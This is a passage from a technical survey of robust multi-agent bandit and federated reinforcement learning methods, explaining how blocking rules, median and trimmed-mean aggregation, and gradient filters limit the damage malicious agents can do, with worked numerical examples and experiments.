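Cooperation reduces regret by letting each agent explore only a few arms. Vial and colleagues started from the method in *The Gossiping Insert-Eliminate Algorithm for Multi-Agent Bandits* (Chawla, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2020), which assumes that all agents are honest. Each agent has a sticky set of about K/H arms, which it never drops, and two replaceable arms. It applies the UCB rule only to these active arms.

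Time is divided into phases that grow longer. In the experiments by Vial and colleagues, phase j ends after j² choices, so phase 10 has 19 choices and phase 100 has 199. At the end of each phase, the agent

1. asks a random agent for a recommendation,
2. receives the name of the arm that the other agent chose most often during the phase,
3. if that arm isn't already active, drops whichever of its two replaceable arms it chose less often and puts the recommended arm in its place.

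Agents recommend the arm they chose most often because the UCB rule eventually chooses the best active arm most of the time. Longer phases make the most-chosen arm a better estimate of the best one and give each new arm a longer trial. They also keep communication rare, with 1,000 requests in a million choices.

*Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) illustrates the method with three honest agents and six arms, numbered from best to worst. The agents' sticky sets are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. At first, the agent with arms 1 and 2 wrongly ranks arm 3 as best, and another agent that has arm 1 as a replaceable arm drops it. This does no lasting damage, because arm 1 remains in the first agent's sticky set. That agent eventually identifies arm 1 as the best and recommends it, and the others pass it on. Each agent's active set then stops changing,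 so each explores three worse arms instead of five.

The benefit of cooperating grows with the number of agents. With 100 arms and 25 honest agents, each agent has four sticky arms and two replaceable ones. Once the best arm has reached everyone, an agent has at most five worse arms to rule out, compared with 99 if it worked alone. Chawla and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on the numbers of arms and agents, even if every agent could see all the others' choices and rewards.

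### How one malicious agent removes the benefit

If one malicious agent joins the 25 honest ones, an honest agent asks it for advice about once in 25 phases, and the malicious agent can name a different bad arm each time. There are 10,000 phases in 100 million choices, so it gets about 400 chances. The honest agent's sticky set leaves out only 95 bad arms, or 96 if the set includes the best arm, so the malicious agent can name each of them about four times.

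The honest agent has to test each of these arms, because the UCB rule gives a large bonus to any arm the agent has rarely tried. If the agent drops an arm and later gets it back, the bonus has grown, so the agent tries the arm again. Over a long run, it tests almost every arm about as often as it would alone. Vial and colleagues prove that regret without blocking can therefore be of order K · log T/Δ, however many honest agents there are.

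The malicious agent can do little more than waste the honest agent's time. When the honest agent receives a new arm, it keeps the replaceable arm it has chosen more often, so once it has clearly identified the best arm, bad recommendations cannot replace that arm.

### The blocking rule

Vial and colleagues add one rule to the method. If an agent receives a recommendation at the end of phase j − 1 and the recommended arm isn't the one the agent chooses most in phase j, the agent blocks the recommender until phase j^η. η is greater than 1, and was 2 in the experiments. With η = 2, a malicious agent that recommends a bad arm whenever it can, and is blocked every time, faces roughly the following schedule.

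| Caught in phase | Blocked until phase | Choices made by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 10¹⁶ |

In 100 million choices, this agent can waste the honest agent's time only about three times, instead of 400.

Blocks have to lengthen as the run goes on. If every block lasted 100 phases, a malicious agent could return about 100 times in 10,000 phases, and its number of bad recommendations would grow in proportion to the number of phases. Permanent blocks would stop it sooner, but they would also permanently exclude honest agents that made mistakes. Early in the run, an honest agent often recommends the wrong arm because it has seen few rewards. Other agents block it when that arm does badly, but they need its recommendations again once it has found a better arm.

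The length of a block depends only on the phase, not on the recommender's record. An agent that gives good advice for 10,000 phases and then names a bad arm is blocked for as long as one that has lied from the start. An adversary therefore gains nothing by first building up trust, as it could in a system that trusted agents more after good advice. It could escape a block by returning under a new name, so the algorithm needs fixed identities.

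The test is also unreliable at first, because a new arm gets many trials whatever its quality. Suppose an agent has long known an arm with an average reward of 0.8, and someone recommends a new arm with an average of 0.3. In phase 100, the bonus leads the agent to choose the bad arm in about 110 of the 199 choices. Since the agent chose the bad arm most often, it doesn't block the recommender. If the same thing happens in phase 1,000, the agent chooses the bad arm in only about 215 of 1,999 choices and blocks the recommender. The test takes even longer to become reliable when the arms' average rewards are closer.

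### Why the regret stays low

The proof divides the run into early, intermediate and late regimes.

In the early regime, honest agents may not know the best arm and may block one another by accident. The proof relies on one honest agent having the best arm in its sticky set. Eventually that agent always recommends that arm, and the other honest agents can recognise it as the best. Their earlier blocks on that agent expire, and each of them eventually asks that agent for advice. The time this takes doesn't depend on T, so the early regime adds a constant to the regret.

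That constant can be very large. If agents' judgements become reliable only in phase 1,000, an accidental block placed just before then lasts until about phase 1,000,000, which ends after 10¹² choices.

In the intermediate regime, every honest agent has found the best arm, but blocks are still short enough for malicious agents to return often. The proof assumes the worst case, in which they make an honest agent test all K arms. The resulting regret stays limited because this regime ends after T^(1/K) choices. The regret from each arm grows with the logarithm of the number of choices, and the logarithm of T^(1/K) is (ln T)/K, so the K arms together add no more regret than a single arm does over the whole run. For realistic values of T, this regime is usually empty. With 100 arms and 100 million choices, T^(1/K) is only 1.2, so the intermediate regime would end before the early one does.

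In the late regime, honest agents always recommend the best arm, so blocks affect only malicious agents. Each new block lasts until the phase number has been squared, if η = 2. A malicious agent's last bad recommendation comes at time T at the latest, the one before it at about √T, the one before that at about T^(1/4), and so on. The regret that an arm has caused by a given time is proportional to the logarithm of that time. Even if the malicious agent names a different arm on each occasion, the total is at most proportional to

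ln T · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2 · ln T

So each malicious agent can do only as much damage as a fixed number of additional arms, however long the run. An honest agent also has to explore its own K/H sticky arms, and its regret is therefore of order

(f + K/H) · log T / Δ

plus the constant from the early regime. This holds whatever strategy the malicious agents use.

### How large the saving is

The theorem also gives the coefficient of log T. If all worse arms have the same gap Δ and each agent has S sticky arms, the part of the regret that grows with T is at most

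(4α · ln T / Δ) · [ (2η − 1)/(η − 1) · (f + 2) + S + 1 ]

The factor in front is the regret from one bad arm, so the square brackets give the number of bad arms that would cause the same regret. With 100 arms, 25 honest agents, 10 malicious ones, four sticky arms each and η = 2, this number is

3 · (10 + 2) + 5 = 41

An agent working alone has 99 bad arms to explore, so cooperation cuts the limit by more than half. The malicious agents still add many arms to this limit, which would be 5 if every agent were honest and none used blocking. With one malicious agent, the limit is 14, but without blocking it could be of the same order as 99.

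The benefit of cooperation can disappear when the gaps differ, because the theorem assumes that malicious agents recommend the arms with the largest 1/Δ, those closest to the best one. In the synthetic experiment described below, the best arm has an average of 0.95, the second best has 0.85, and the other 98 have averages drawn at random between 0 and 0.85. If those 98 are evenly spread, adding up 1/Δ with the theorem's weights gives about 280 for an agent that cooperates and 270 for one that works alone. The theorem's limit is the smaller of the two, so here it guarantees no benefit from cooperation. If the arms that the cooperating agent has to explore were instead typical of all the worse arms, its total would be only about 110.

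The constant from the early regime is a more serious limitation. According to a 2022 restatement of the result by Vial and colleagues, one part of the constant grows as (S/Δ²)^(2βη/(β − 1)), where Δ is the gap between the two best arms and phase j ends after j^β choices. With β = η = 2, S = 4 and Δ = 0.1, this is 400⁸, or about 7 × 10²⁰, even without constant factors. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed the number of choices, and the bound is uninformative even for a run of a trillion choices. The theorem does show that malicious agents can't make cooperation useless forever.

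### Why malicious agents can outnumber honest ones

Robust aggregation fails once half the participants are Byzantine, but blocking has no such limit. An honest agent judges a recommended arm by trying it and observing the reward, which false recommendations can't change, no matter how many agents make them.

Whether collaboration helps therefore depends on how f compares with the number of arms, not with the number of honest agents. Suppose there are 10,000 arms, 10 honest agents and 1,000 malicious ones, so 99% of the agents are malicious. Then f + K/H is 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000, a fifth of the number of arms. With equal gaps, 1,000 sticky arms per agent and η = 2, the theorem's coefficient is 3 · 1,002 + 1,001 = 4,007, compared with 9,999 for an agent working alone.

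In the 100-arm example, the coefficient stays below 99 even when malicious agents outnumber the 25 honest ones, as long as there are at most 29 of them. With more malicious agents, the theorem gives the same limit as for an agent working alone, because recommendations can never make an agent explore more than all K arms. An honest agent therefore risks little by taking part, except in the early regime.

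A large malicious majority makes the early regime longer. In the example with 10,000 arms, an honest agent has 1,009 others to ask, and at first it has less than a 1% chance of asking another honest one. It has to block many malicious agents, one at a time, before it is likely to hear of the best arm.

### Experiments

Vial and colleagues tested blocking on the synthetic rewards described above, with 25 honest agents and 10 malicious ones. In the first of two attacks, a malicious agent recommends a random arm other than the best. In the second, it knows how often its victim has chosen each arm and recommends the one chosen least, excluding the best arm and the victim's active arms. The UCB rule gives this arm a large bonus, so the victim tries it often in the next phase and may drop a better arm to keep it.

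They compared blocking with two baselines. In one, agents ignored one another and used only the UCB rule, and in the other they used Chawla and colleagues' method without blocking. When Vial and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with 100 trials, the 2021 rule had lower average regret than both baselines under both attacks, as long as every agent could contact every other. Agents thus benefited from cooperation long before the theorem guarantees it, which is consistent with the theorem because it must also hold under much worse luck and more harmful recommendations than these attacks produced.

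Both papers also replaced the invented average rewards with ones derived from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The 2022 paper reports that its main conclusions still held. These tests show that blocking works with more realistic gaps between arms, but they are still simulations in which each film's average stayed fixed and was the same for every agent, and the malicious agents used prescribed strategies.

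In the synthetic experiments, the researchers also guaranteed one of the theorem's assumptions by redrawing the random sticky sets whenever these left out the best arm.

### What the guarantee assumes

At least one honest agent must have the best arm in its sticky set. Otherwise, all honest agents may drop that arm. They then lose at least the gap between the best and second-best arms on every choice, so their regret grows in proportion to T. If everyone were honest, the agents could divide the arms among themselves. But with 25 honest agents and 10 malicious ones, this would give the best arm to a malicious agent 29% of the time.

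Vial and colleagues therefore suggest that each agent draw its sticky set at random, so that the sets overlap. Four arms each are too few to make this reliable, because with 100 arms and 25 honest agents, the chance that no honest agent draws the best arm is 0.96²⁵, or 36%. With 17 arms each, the chance falls below 1%, but the theorem's coefficient rises from 41 to 54.

To choose the size of these sets, agents need a rough idea of how many of them are honest. If they believed there were 50 honest agents when there were only 25, they would expect nine sticky arms each to keep the risk below 1%, but the actual risk would be over 9%. An estimate that is too low is safer but makes each agent explore more arms than necessary.

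Vial and colleagues also describe how to avoid the assumption by counting only the arms that honest agents know at the start. The aim is then to find and spread the best of those arms. This fits restaurant reviews, since no one can honestly recommend a restaurant that no honest diner has visited.

All honest agents must also face the same average rewards, and these must not change over time. If two diners have different tastes, one may honestly recommend a restaurant that the other dislikes and be blocked for it. Unlike the accidental blocks of the early regime, these blocks don't become rarer as the agents learn. The diners would grow more certain of their different favourites and block each other for increasingly long periods.

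Finally, every agent must be able to contact every other, so that each honest agent can eventually hear about the best arm directly from the agent that keeps it. In a sparse network, the best arm has to pass from neighbour to neighbour, and accidental blocks can stop it from reaching some honest agents for an extremely long time.

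## How blocking can cut honest agents off from one another

In many networks, an agent can ask only a few others for advice. A diner, for example, asks friends and colleagues but never meets most of the people who know the town's restaurants. In 2022, Vial and colleagues studied the general case of connected networks with two-way links. They showed that the 2021 rule can fail badly in such networks, and they proposed a more cautious rule that avoids this failure.

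### Why accidental blocks matter more in sparse networks

Accidental blocks caused by unlucky samples stop once agents have made on the order of 1/Δ² choices. Vial and colleagues also list a cause that more samples can't remove. The adviser's own arms may all be much worse than the other agent's, so even its best recommendation is poor until a better arm reaches it. In a sparse network, each agent that has to pass on the best arm gives poor advice until it receives that arm. Its neighbours may block it for that, and may no longer be asking for its advice when it has a good arm to recommend.

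Agents with few neighbours are also easier to isolate. Suppose an agent has blocked each of its honest neighbours independently with probability one half. With 24 honest neighbours, the chance that it has blocked all of them is about one in 17 million. With six, the chance is one in 64, and in a group of 25 such agents, the chance that at least one has blocked all its honest neighbours is about one in three.

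An isolated agent can do worse than one that never cooperated, because it can choose only from its own active arms. In the synthetic experiment, each agent had six active arms out of 100. If those six are random ones with average rewards between 0 and 0.85, the best of them averages about 0.73, which is 0.22 below the best arm overall. An agent limited to these arms has a regret of about 220,000 over a million choices. For an agent working alone with all 100 arms, the theoretical limit on regret is about 60,000.

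### Honest agents on a line

Vial and colleagues prove that the 2021 rule can fail when honest agents form a line and are all linked to the same malicious agent. The agent at one end of the line starts with the best arm. The malicious agent recommends mediocre arms at times chosen so that the honest agents block one another. The agent at the other end then has almost linear regret until T is doubly exponential in the number of agents, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

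A simplified example shows how the delay builds up. Suppose agent 1 has an arm with an average of 0.9, and the other honest agents have only arms with an average of 0.1. Suppose also that every agent immediately recognises its favourite, meaning the best of its active arms. A block that starts in phase j lasts until phase j².

1. Shortly before phase 10, the malicious agent tells agent 3 about an arm with an average of 0.5, which becomes agent 3's favourite.
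2. Agent 3 then asks agent 2, which honestly recommends an arm with an average of 0.1. In phase 10, agent 3 prefers its new arm and blocks agent 2 until phase 100.
3. Agent 2 asks agent 1 and learns about the best arm, but agent 3 is no longer asking agent 2.
4. Shortly before phase 100, the malicious agent tells agent 4 about an arm with an average of 0.6. Agent 4 asks agent 3, which recommends the arm with an average of 0.5, and agent 4 blocks it until about phase 10,000.
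5. Soon after phase 100, agent 3 asks agent 2 again and learns about the best arm, but agent 4 is no longer asking agent 3.

The malicious agent repeats this along the line with a slightly better mediocre arm each time. If phase j ends after j² choices, the best arm arrives at roughly the following times.

| Agent | Phase | Choices made by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 |
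| 4 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 5 | 100 million | 10¹⁶ |
| 6 | 10¹⁶ | 10³² |

A block that starts in phase j lasts until phase j^2, so the exponent doubles with every agent. The 25th agent would have to wait until phase 10^(8.4 million). Shorter blocks would not solve the problem. If a block lasted only until phase j^1.5, the 25th agent would still have to wait until about phase 10^(11,000).

Throughout the attack, nobody blocks the malicious agent. Each arm it recommends is better than any arm its victim has, so the victim chooses that arm most often and the recommendation passes the test. The honest neighbour fails the same test because it has not yet heard about a better arm.

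Agents choose at random whom to ask, so the malicious agent can't control the timing exactly. For instance, agent 3 might ask agent 4 first and learn about the arm with an average of 0.6 before agent 4 has a reason to block it. The malicious agent can then try again with a slightly better arm. Even if it succeeded with only every third agent on a line of 25, it would square the phase number eight times.

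### A more cautious rule

Under the refined rule, an agent blocks an adviser only if both of these conditions hold:

1. It has chosen the recommended arm too few times, compared with a threshold that rises as the run goes on.
2. Its own favourite, the arm it chooses most often in a phase, has stayed the same for some time.

The first condition is more lenient than the old test, which the recommended arm passed only if the agent chose it more than any other. Suppose an agent's favourite arm has an average of 0.80, and a neighbour recommends an arm with an average of 0.78 that the agent has already tried. With the UCB bonus used in the experiments, an agent choosing between these two arms from the start will choose the worse one about 72,000 times in its first million choices. The old rule would block the neighbour because the agent still chooses the better arm more often. The agent would choose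 an arm with an average of 0.3 only about 215 times, so a threshold of 10,000 would separate the nearly correct advice from the bad advice.

The threshold can't stay at 10,000, because the number of times an agent chooses a bad arm grows with the logarithm of time. A threshold that grows faster will eventually exceed that number for every arm except the best, and from then on bad advice will always meet the first condition.

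The second condition stops the attack on the line. Suppose it lets an agent block others in phase j only if the agent's favourite has stayed the same since phase ∛j. To block in phase 1,000, an agent must have had the same favourite since phase 10. If agent 3 gets a new favourite in phase 8, it can't block anyone before phase 512. It has three neighbours, so by then it will have asked agent 2 about 170 times, and it will learn about the best arm soon after agent 2 does.

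The malicious agent could give agent 3 another new favourite, but that would only restart the waiting period. Well-timed mediocre advice, which caused blocks under the old rule, prevents them under the new one. The rule includes the wait because an agent that has just changed its favourite may know more than its neighbours, so their advice is not evidence that they are dishonest.

### Why honest agents eventually stop blocking one another

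The malicious agent might instead leave agent 3's favourite alone until agent 3 can block again. The proof must show that this also fails. It has three steps, outlined below for two honest neighbours, A and B, with the cube root as the waiting period.

After enough phases, each honest agent's favourite arm is about as good as the best of its active arms. The agent doesn't drop its favourite for a clearly worse arm, so the favourite can only improve, apart from changes between nearly equal arms. If another agent recommends an arm about as good as the favourite, the agent chooses that arm many times.

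A can block B in phase 1,000 only if A has had the same favourite since phase 10. Any block that B placed on A by phase 10 expires by phase 100, which leaves B about 900 phases to ask A and receive that favourite. B might block A again in that time, but only if B already has a clearly better arm. Either way, by phase 1,000 B has an arm that is about as good as A's favourite or better.

B therefore recommends an arm about as good as A's favourite. A chooses that arm often enough that the first condition for a block isn't met, so A doesn't block B.

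In a real run the phases would be much later, because the second step relies on agents judging arms correctly from the start of the waiting period. That period must also be long enough for old blocks to expire. If A had to keep the same favourite only from phase 900 onward, a block that B placed on A in phase 50 could still be active until phase 2,500. B might then never have received A's favourite. The second step also requires links to work in both directions, because A judges B's advice fairly only if B has been able to ask A.

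Once honest agents have stopped blocking one another and the old blocks have expired, the best arm spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Each agent that doesn't know it asks a random neighbour in every phase until one recommends it. On a line of 25 honest agents, each with one malicious neighbour, most agents ask the neighbour that knows the best arm about one time in three, so the arm takes about 70 phases to spread from one end to the other.

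### Only an agent's own neighbours matter in the long run

For the new rule, Vial and colleagues prove that an honest agent with d malicious neighbours has regret of order

(d + K/H) · log T / Δ

plus a term that doesn't depend on T. When everyone can contact everyone, d equals f, and this is the same as the earlier bound.

Malicious agents elsewhere in the network do not appear in the long-run term because they can influence an agent only through its neighbours. Once all honest agents have the best arm, they recommend only that arm. A malicious neighbour can still recommend a bad arm directly, but by then the agent's favourite no longer changes, and the agent chooses every other arm less often than the threshold requires. Both conditions for a block therefore hold, and the agent blocks the malicious neighbour for longer and longer periods.

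With 100 arms and 25 honest agents, K/H is 4. The sum d + K/H is 14 for an agent with ten malicious neighbours, 6 for an agent with two, and 4 for an agent with none, the same as if everyone in the network were honest. An agent with many links may learn of the best arm sooner, but each malicious neighbour it is linked to adds to its long-run regret.

For the guarantee to hold, honest agents must have a path to one another that doesn't pass through malicious ones, but an individual agent may have more malicious neighbours than honest ones. Methods that pool reward estimates usually require more of the network. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023) proves that honest agents in its system do better together than alone if each has at least 3b + 1 neighbours, where b is the largest number of malicious neighbours that any agent may have. On the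 line, b is 1, so each agent would need four neighbours, but most have three and the two at the ends have two.

### What the constant term hides

The term that doesn't depend on T covers the period before the best arm has reached all honest agents and they can reliably block malicious neighbours. It includes the time honest agents need to judge arms correctly, which was already enormous in the bound for complete networks, and the time the best arm takes to spread, which depends on the shape of the network. Bottlenecks slow the spread, just as they slow model averaging among participants without a server. Malicious neighbours also slow it, because each request to one is a missed chance to hear from an honest agent.

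Malicious agents anywhere in the network can therefore still affect an agent's regret early on. If they delay the agents that connect it to the holder of the best arm, it waits longer to learn of that arm, even if it has no malicious neighbours. Their effect is local only in the term of the regret that grows with T.

The waiting period before a block also delays an agent's defence against malicious neighbours. With the cube root, an agent that first learns about the best arm in phase 100 can't block anyone before phase 1,000,000, which is after 10¹² choices. Until then, a malicious neighbour can make it test every arm, and it may gain nothing from cooperating. A shorter waiting period would let the agent defend itself sooner, but would make it more likely to block an honest neighbour that hasn't yet had time to catch up.

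The new rule also doesn't stop honest agents with different preferences from blocking each other, because each has a stable favourite option and rarely chooses the other's.

### Experiments on random networks

To test the rules on sparser networks, Vial and colleagues repeated the synthetic experiment with its 25 honest and 10 malicious agents, but linked each pair of agents with probability 1, 1/2 or 1/4. The table gives an honest agent's average number of neighbours and what that implies for the long-run bound.

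| Link probability | Honest neighbours | Malicious neighbours | d + K/H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| 1/2 | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| 1/4 | 6 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

The long-run bound is lower for sparser networks because their agents have fewer malicious neighbours. As links became scarcer, however, the old rule lost the advantage it had on the complete network. With a link probability of 1/2, it could do worse than the method without blocking, and with 1/4, worse than no communication. The refined rule did not fall behind in this way.

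Unlike in the attack on the line, the malicious agents in these experiments did not try to make honest agents block one another. Accidental blocking can therefore make cooperation harmful even when no attacker plans it, if agents have few enough neighbours. The delays were far smaller than in the worst case because a random network usually has many paths between two agents, so information about the best arm can get around a block that would stop it on a line.

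## Pooling reward reports and policy updates robustly

Agents that block bad advisers exchange only the names of arms. They could learn more from each message by sharing the rewards they observed. If 25 agents have each tried an arm 40 times, together they have 1,000 trials of it. But a dishonest agent can then report any reward, so honest agents need to combine the reports with robust rules like those that servers apply to gradients.

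*Competitive Collaborative Learning* (Awerbuch and Kleinberg, 2008) studies an especially hard version of this problem, in which users repeatedly choose among products whose quality may change over time, and some users are dishonest. If honest users make up at least a fixed fraction of the total and form groups with identical tastes, the paper's algorithm brings their average regret down to any small constant chosen in advance. The time this takes grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size (polylogarithmically). A user learning alone would need at least one round per product just to try them all.

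### Estimating rewards from many reports

Later work obtained sharper results for arms with fixed average rewards. *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents* (Mitra, Adibi and colleagues, 2022) studies arms described by d features. A restaurant's features might be its price, distance and spiciness. Its average reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the unknown weights are the same for every restaurant and every agent. Trying one restaurant therefore gives information about the others.

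A trusted server coordinates N agents, of whom fewer than half are Byzantine. The server works in epochs and keeps a list of arms that might still be the best. In the first epoch it aims to estimate each arm's average reward to within about ε = 1/2, and it halves ε in every later epoch. In each epoch

1. the server decides how many trials of each remaining arm it needs and gives every agent one N-th of them,
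2. each agent tries the arms, fits the d weights to the rewards it saw and sends the weights to the server,
3. the server uses each agent's weights to predict the reward of every remaining arm, and takes the median of the N predictions for each arm,
4. the server removes every arm whose median is more than 2γ below the highest one.

In step 1, the server chooses a small set of arms to test, with features that differ enough to reveal all the weights. The size of this set depends mainly on d. In step 3, the server takes the median of the agents' predicted rewards for each arm. Mitra and colleagues found that combining the agents' weights into one robust estimate, and predicting rewards from that, can multiply the regret by √d. The median avoids this problem because each prediction is a single number.

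The margin γ must allow for both chance and lies. If it is too small, the server may remove the best arm, which never returns. If it is too large, agents waste time on bad arms. Mitra and colleagues use

γ = C · (1 + (f/N)·√N) · ε

where C is a constant. The 1 covers chance errors and the second term covers the liars.

Suppose 10 of 100 agents are liars and all predict a very high reward for a bad arm. The median of the 100 predictions is then at about the 56th percentile of the honest ones, 0.14 standard deviations too high. Chance alone would typically move the median of 90 honest predictions by 0.13 standard deviations. If the group grows to 10,000 agents and the share of liars stays at 10%, the chance error falls to 0.013, but the liars still shift the median by 0.14.

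With high probability, each honest agent's regret over T choices is of order

(f/N + 1/√N) · √(dT)

apart from logarithmic factors. An agent working alone has a regret of order √(dT), so the factor in brackets is the fraction of that regret that remains after cooperation, ignoring constants.

| Agents | No liars | 10% liars | 30% liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
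| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The method needs little communication, since agents report once per epoch and the number of epochs grows only with the logarithm of NT. However, the server has to know f/N to set the margin. The agents must also all have the same weights, so the model doesn't cover agents with different preferences, such as diners who disagree about spicy food.

Mitra and colleagues extend the method to arms whose features change over time, with the same regret bound. They also cover rewards that depend nonlinearly on the weighted sum, such as the probability of a click. For these rewards, the server does have to estimate the whole vector of weights, and the 1/√N in the bound becomes √(d/N), so the bound shows no benefit from cooperation unless there are more agents than features.

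### Why the liars' share sets a floor

The term (f/N)·√(dT) remains even with a million agents. Mitra and colleagues prove that some such term is unavoidable, using a problem with only two arms. If the arms' average rewards differ by Δ, the strength of the evidence for the better arm in one honest agent's record after T trials depends on Δ·√T. When Δ is about (f/N)/√T, honest records differ only slightly depending on which arm is better. Liars who make up a share f/N of the group can then submit reports that offset this difference, so that the server receives the same mixture of reports whichever arm is better.

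The server must choose an arm without knowing which world it is in. Choosing the wrong arm T times loses TΔ in reward, or about (f/N)·√T, where Δ is the gap between the arms and f/N is the fraction of agents that lie. If 10% of agents lie and the server makes 10,000 choices, the arms would differ by 0.001 and the loss would be about 10. More agents would not help, because they would only add reports with the same mixture.

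The lower bound has no factor √d, and Mitra and colleagues leave open whether the liars' term needs one. With 100 features, the upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of ten. The proof of the lower bound assumes that the server always gives all agents the same arm, as the paper's algorithms do, and that each agent is Byzantine independently with probability f/N.

These losses are small compared with those of a lone agent whose rewards an attacker can bias. If the attacker can do this in a share η of the T rounds, the agent can't avoid a regret of order ηT. With η = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000 instead of 10. The server does better because it receives true reports from most agents in every epoch, although it doesn't know which reports are true.

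### Sharing rewards without a server

DeMABAR, the method in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, lets agents in a network pool their rewards without a server. The arms have no features, so a trial of one arm gives no information about another. Agents work in synchronised epochs, each about four times as long as the one before. In each epoch an agent

1. uses its estimates from the previous epoch to decide how often to try each arm, trying arms less often the worse they look,
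2. spends the rest of the epoch on the arm that looks best,
3. sends its neighbours the sum of its rewards from each arm and the number of trials it planned,
4. computes its neighbours' average reward for each arm, deletes the most extreme averages at both ends and takes the mean of the rest.

This is the trimmed mean, applied to each arm instead of each model parameter. An agent uses only its neighbours' own reports, since a Byzantine neighbour could alter any report it passed on from others.

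Unlike the server in the method by Mitra and colleagues, agents never permanently discard an arm. They test even the worst-looking arms a few times per epoch so that they can correct mistakes. This retesting matters most when the trimming fails. The paper also studies an attacker who corrupts the rewards that honest agents observe, up to a total amount C. If the attacker reaches more agents than the trimming can handle, false rewards in one epoch cause fewer extra trials of bad arms with each later epoch. The total damage to each agent is then proportional to C divided by the size of the smallest neighbourhood. This retesting doesn't protect against Byzantine agents, who can lie in every epoch without limit.

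Let ρ be the largest share of Byzantine neighbours that agents prepare for, which must be below one half, and let v be the number of agents in a neighbourhood. If all neighbourhoods are the same size and all worse arms have the same gap Δ, the leading part of DeMABAR's regret bound is of order

K · ln²T / ((1 − 2ρ) · v · Δ)

Zhu and colleagues' earlier method has a regret bound of order K · ln T/Δ regardless of neighbourhood size, and cooperation reduces its regret by only a constant factor. DeMABAR's bound falls as neighbourhoods grow but has an extra factor of ln T. For a million choices and ρ = 0.1, ignoring constants, DeMABAR's bound is the lower of the two only when neighbourhoods have more than about 17 agents. Zhu and colleagues also proved a lower bound with the factor 1/v but only one ln T, so neither method is known to be optimal.

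The reduction in communication is much clearer. Under the earlier method, every agent sends a message after each choice, or a million messages over a million choices. With 25 agents, DeMABAR requires at most 17 messages from each.

In the Byzantine experiments, each honest agent had at most one Byzantine neighbour. In one attack, Byzantine agents reversed the arms' quality in their reports and exaggerated how often they had tried each arm. In the other, they added a random bias to each arm's reported reward. DeMABAR had the lowest regret under both attacks, averaged over 50 trials, but agents working alone with a bandit algorithm called FTRL did about as well. The researchers explain that Byzantine agents can't affect agents that work alone, and that the network may have been too small to show the benefits of cooperation.

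The choice of rewards may also have contributed. Their standard deviation was only 0.01, while ten averages drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.9 are typically about 0.07 apart. A lone agent could learn almost everything about an arm from a single trial, so it had little need for other agents' data. These results show that DeMABAR withstands the two attacks, but they are weak evidence that agents should cooperate.

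The proof also requires very long epochs. With ten fully connected agents, ten arms and ρ = 1/3, the paper's formula gives a first epoch of about 21,000 choices and a second of about 85,000. The experiments with ten agents lasted only 50,000 choices, so they may have used smaller constants than the proof.

### Learning a policy together

In a bandit problem, a choice affects only the reward that follows it. In reinforcement learning, each action also changes the situation the agent faces next, so the agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

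Policy gradient methods represent the policy by a list of parameters. An agent follows the policy, records the trajectory of situations, actions and rewards, and estimates the gradient, which is how the expected total reward would change with each parameter. Agents in separate copies of the same environment can send their gradients to a server, which averages them and moves the parameters in the direction that increases the reward. Robust aggregation can replace the average, as in other federated learning.

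Policy gradients are very noisy, which makes adversarial participants harder to detect. The training data also change with the policy, which complicates variance reduction. That technique compares gradients at the old and new parameters on the same examples, but trajectories produced by the new policy aren't a representative sample of what the old one would do. The usual correction is to weight each trajectory by its probability under the old policy divided by its probability under the new one. A trajectory with probability 0.02 under the old policy and 0.04 under the new one gets a weight of one half.

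FedPG-BR, proposed by Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, combines this kind of variance reduction with a filter. The filter assumes that a gradient from a single trajectory is never further than σ from the true one. In each round the server

1. finds the gradients that are within a distance τ of more than half of all the gradients,
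2. averages them and picks the received gradient closest to that average,
3. keeps every gradient within τ of its pick and averages the ones it keeps.

The server first tries a small τ, because honest agents average many trajectories, so their gradients should be close together. With 10 agents and 100 trajectories each, τ can be about 0.96σ. If fewer than N − f gradients pass, the server starts again with τ = 2σ, which is large enough to keep every honest gradient. Any false gradient that passes is at most 3σ from the true one.

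Fan and colleagues prove that the number of trajectories each agent needs to reduce the squared gradient to ε is of order

(1/N^(2/3) + (f/N)^(4/3)) / ε^(5/3)

With 10 agents, the sum in brackets is 0.22 if all are honest and 0.42 if three are Byzantine. It is 1 for a lone agent, so in theory cooperation is still worthwhile even with three Byzantine agents.

Fan and colleagues tested this case on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot run. The Byzantine agents sent random vectors, acted at random while collecting data, or reversed and enlarged their gradients. On the running task, three such agents made two methods without a filter perform worse than a single agent working alone, while FedPG-BR did about as well as it did with ten honest agents. They also designed an attack in which colluding agents estimate the filter's limits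 and send gradients just inside them, but this reduced performance only slightly.

The competing methods in these tests had no defence, so the results don't show whether this filter is better than a simple rule such as the trimmed mean. The server also has to collect its own trajectories between rounds, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible if the agents are hospitals and the trajectories are patients' treatments.

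### Policy learning without a server

In *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024) remove the server and let every agent combine the gradients itself. Byzantine agents can then send different messages to different agents, which can make the honest agents' policies drift apart.

To prevent this, agents exchange parameters several times after each step, using a procedure called averaging agreement. Each exchange halves the upper bound on the distance between honest agents' parameters. The procedure also keeps the average of those parameters from moving by more than a constant multiple of their initial spread. It requires that fewer than a quarter of the agents are Byzantine and that every agent can contact every other agent.

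Agents also have to agree on how much data to collect each round. In most rounds they collect a few trajectories and use them to correct their previous estimate, but occasionally they collect many and compute a new estimate from scratch. They choose between the two at random, so they all use the same random number generator with the same starting value to make the same choice.

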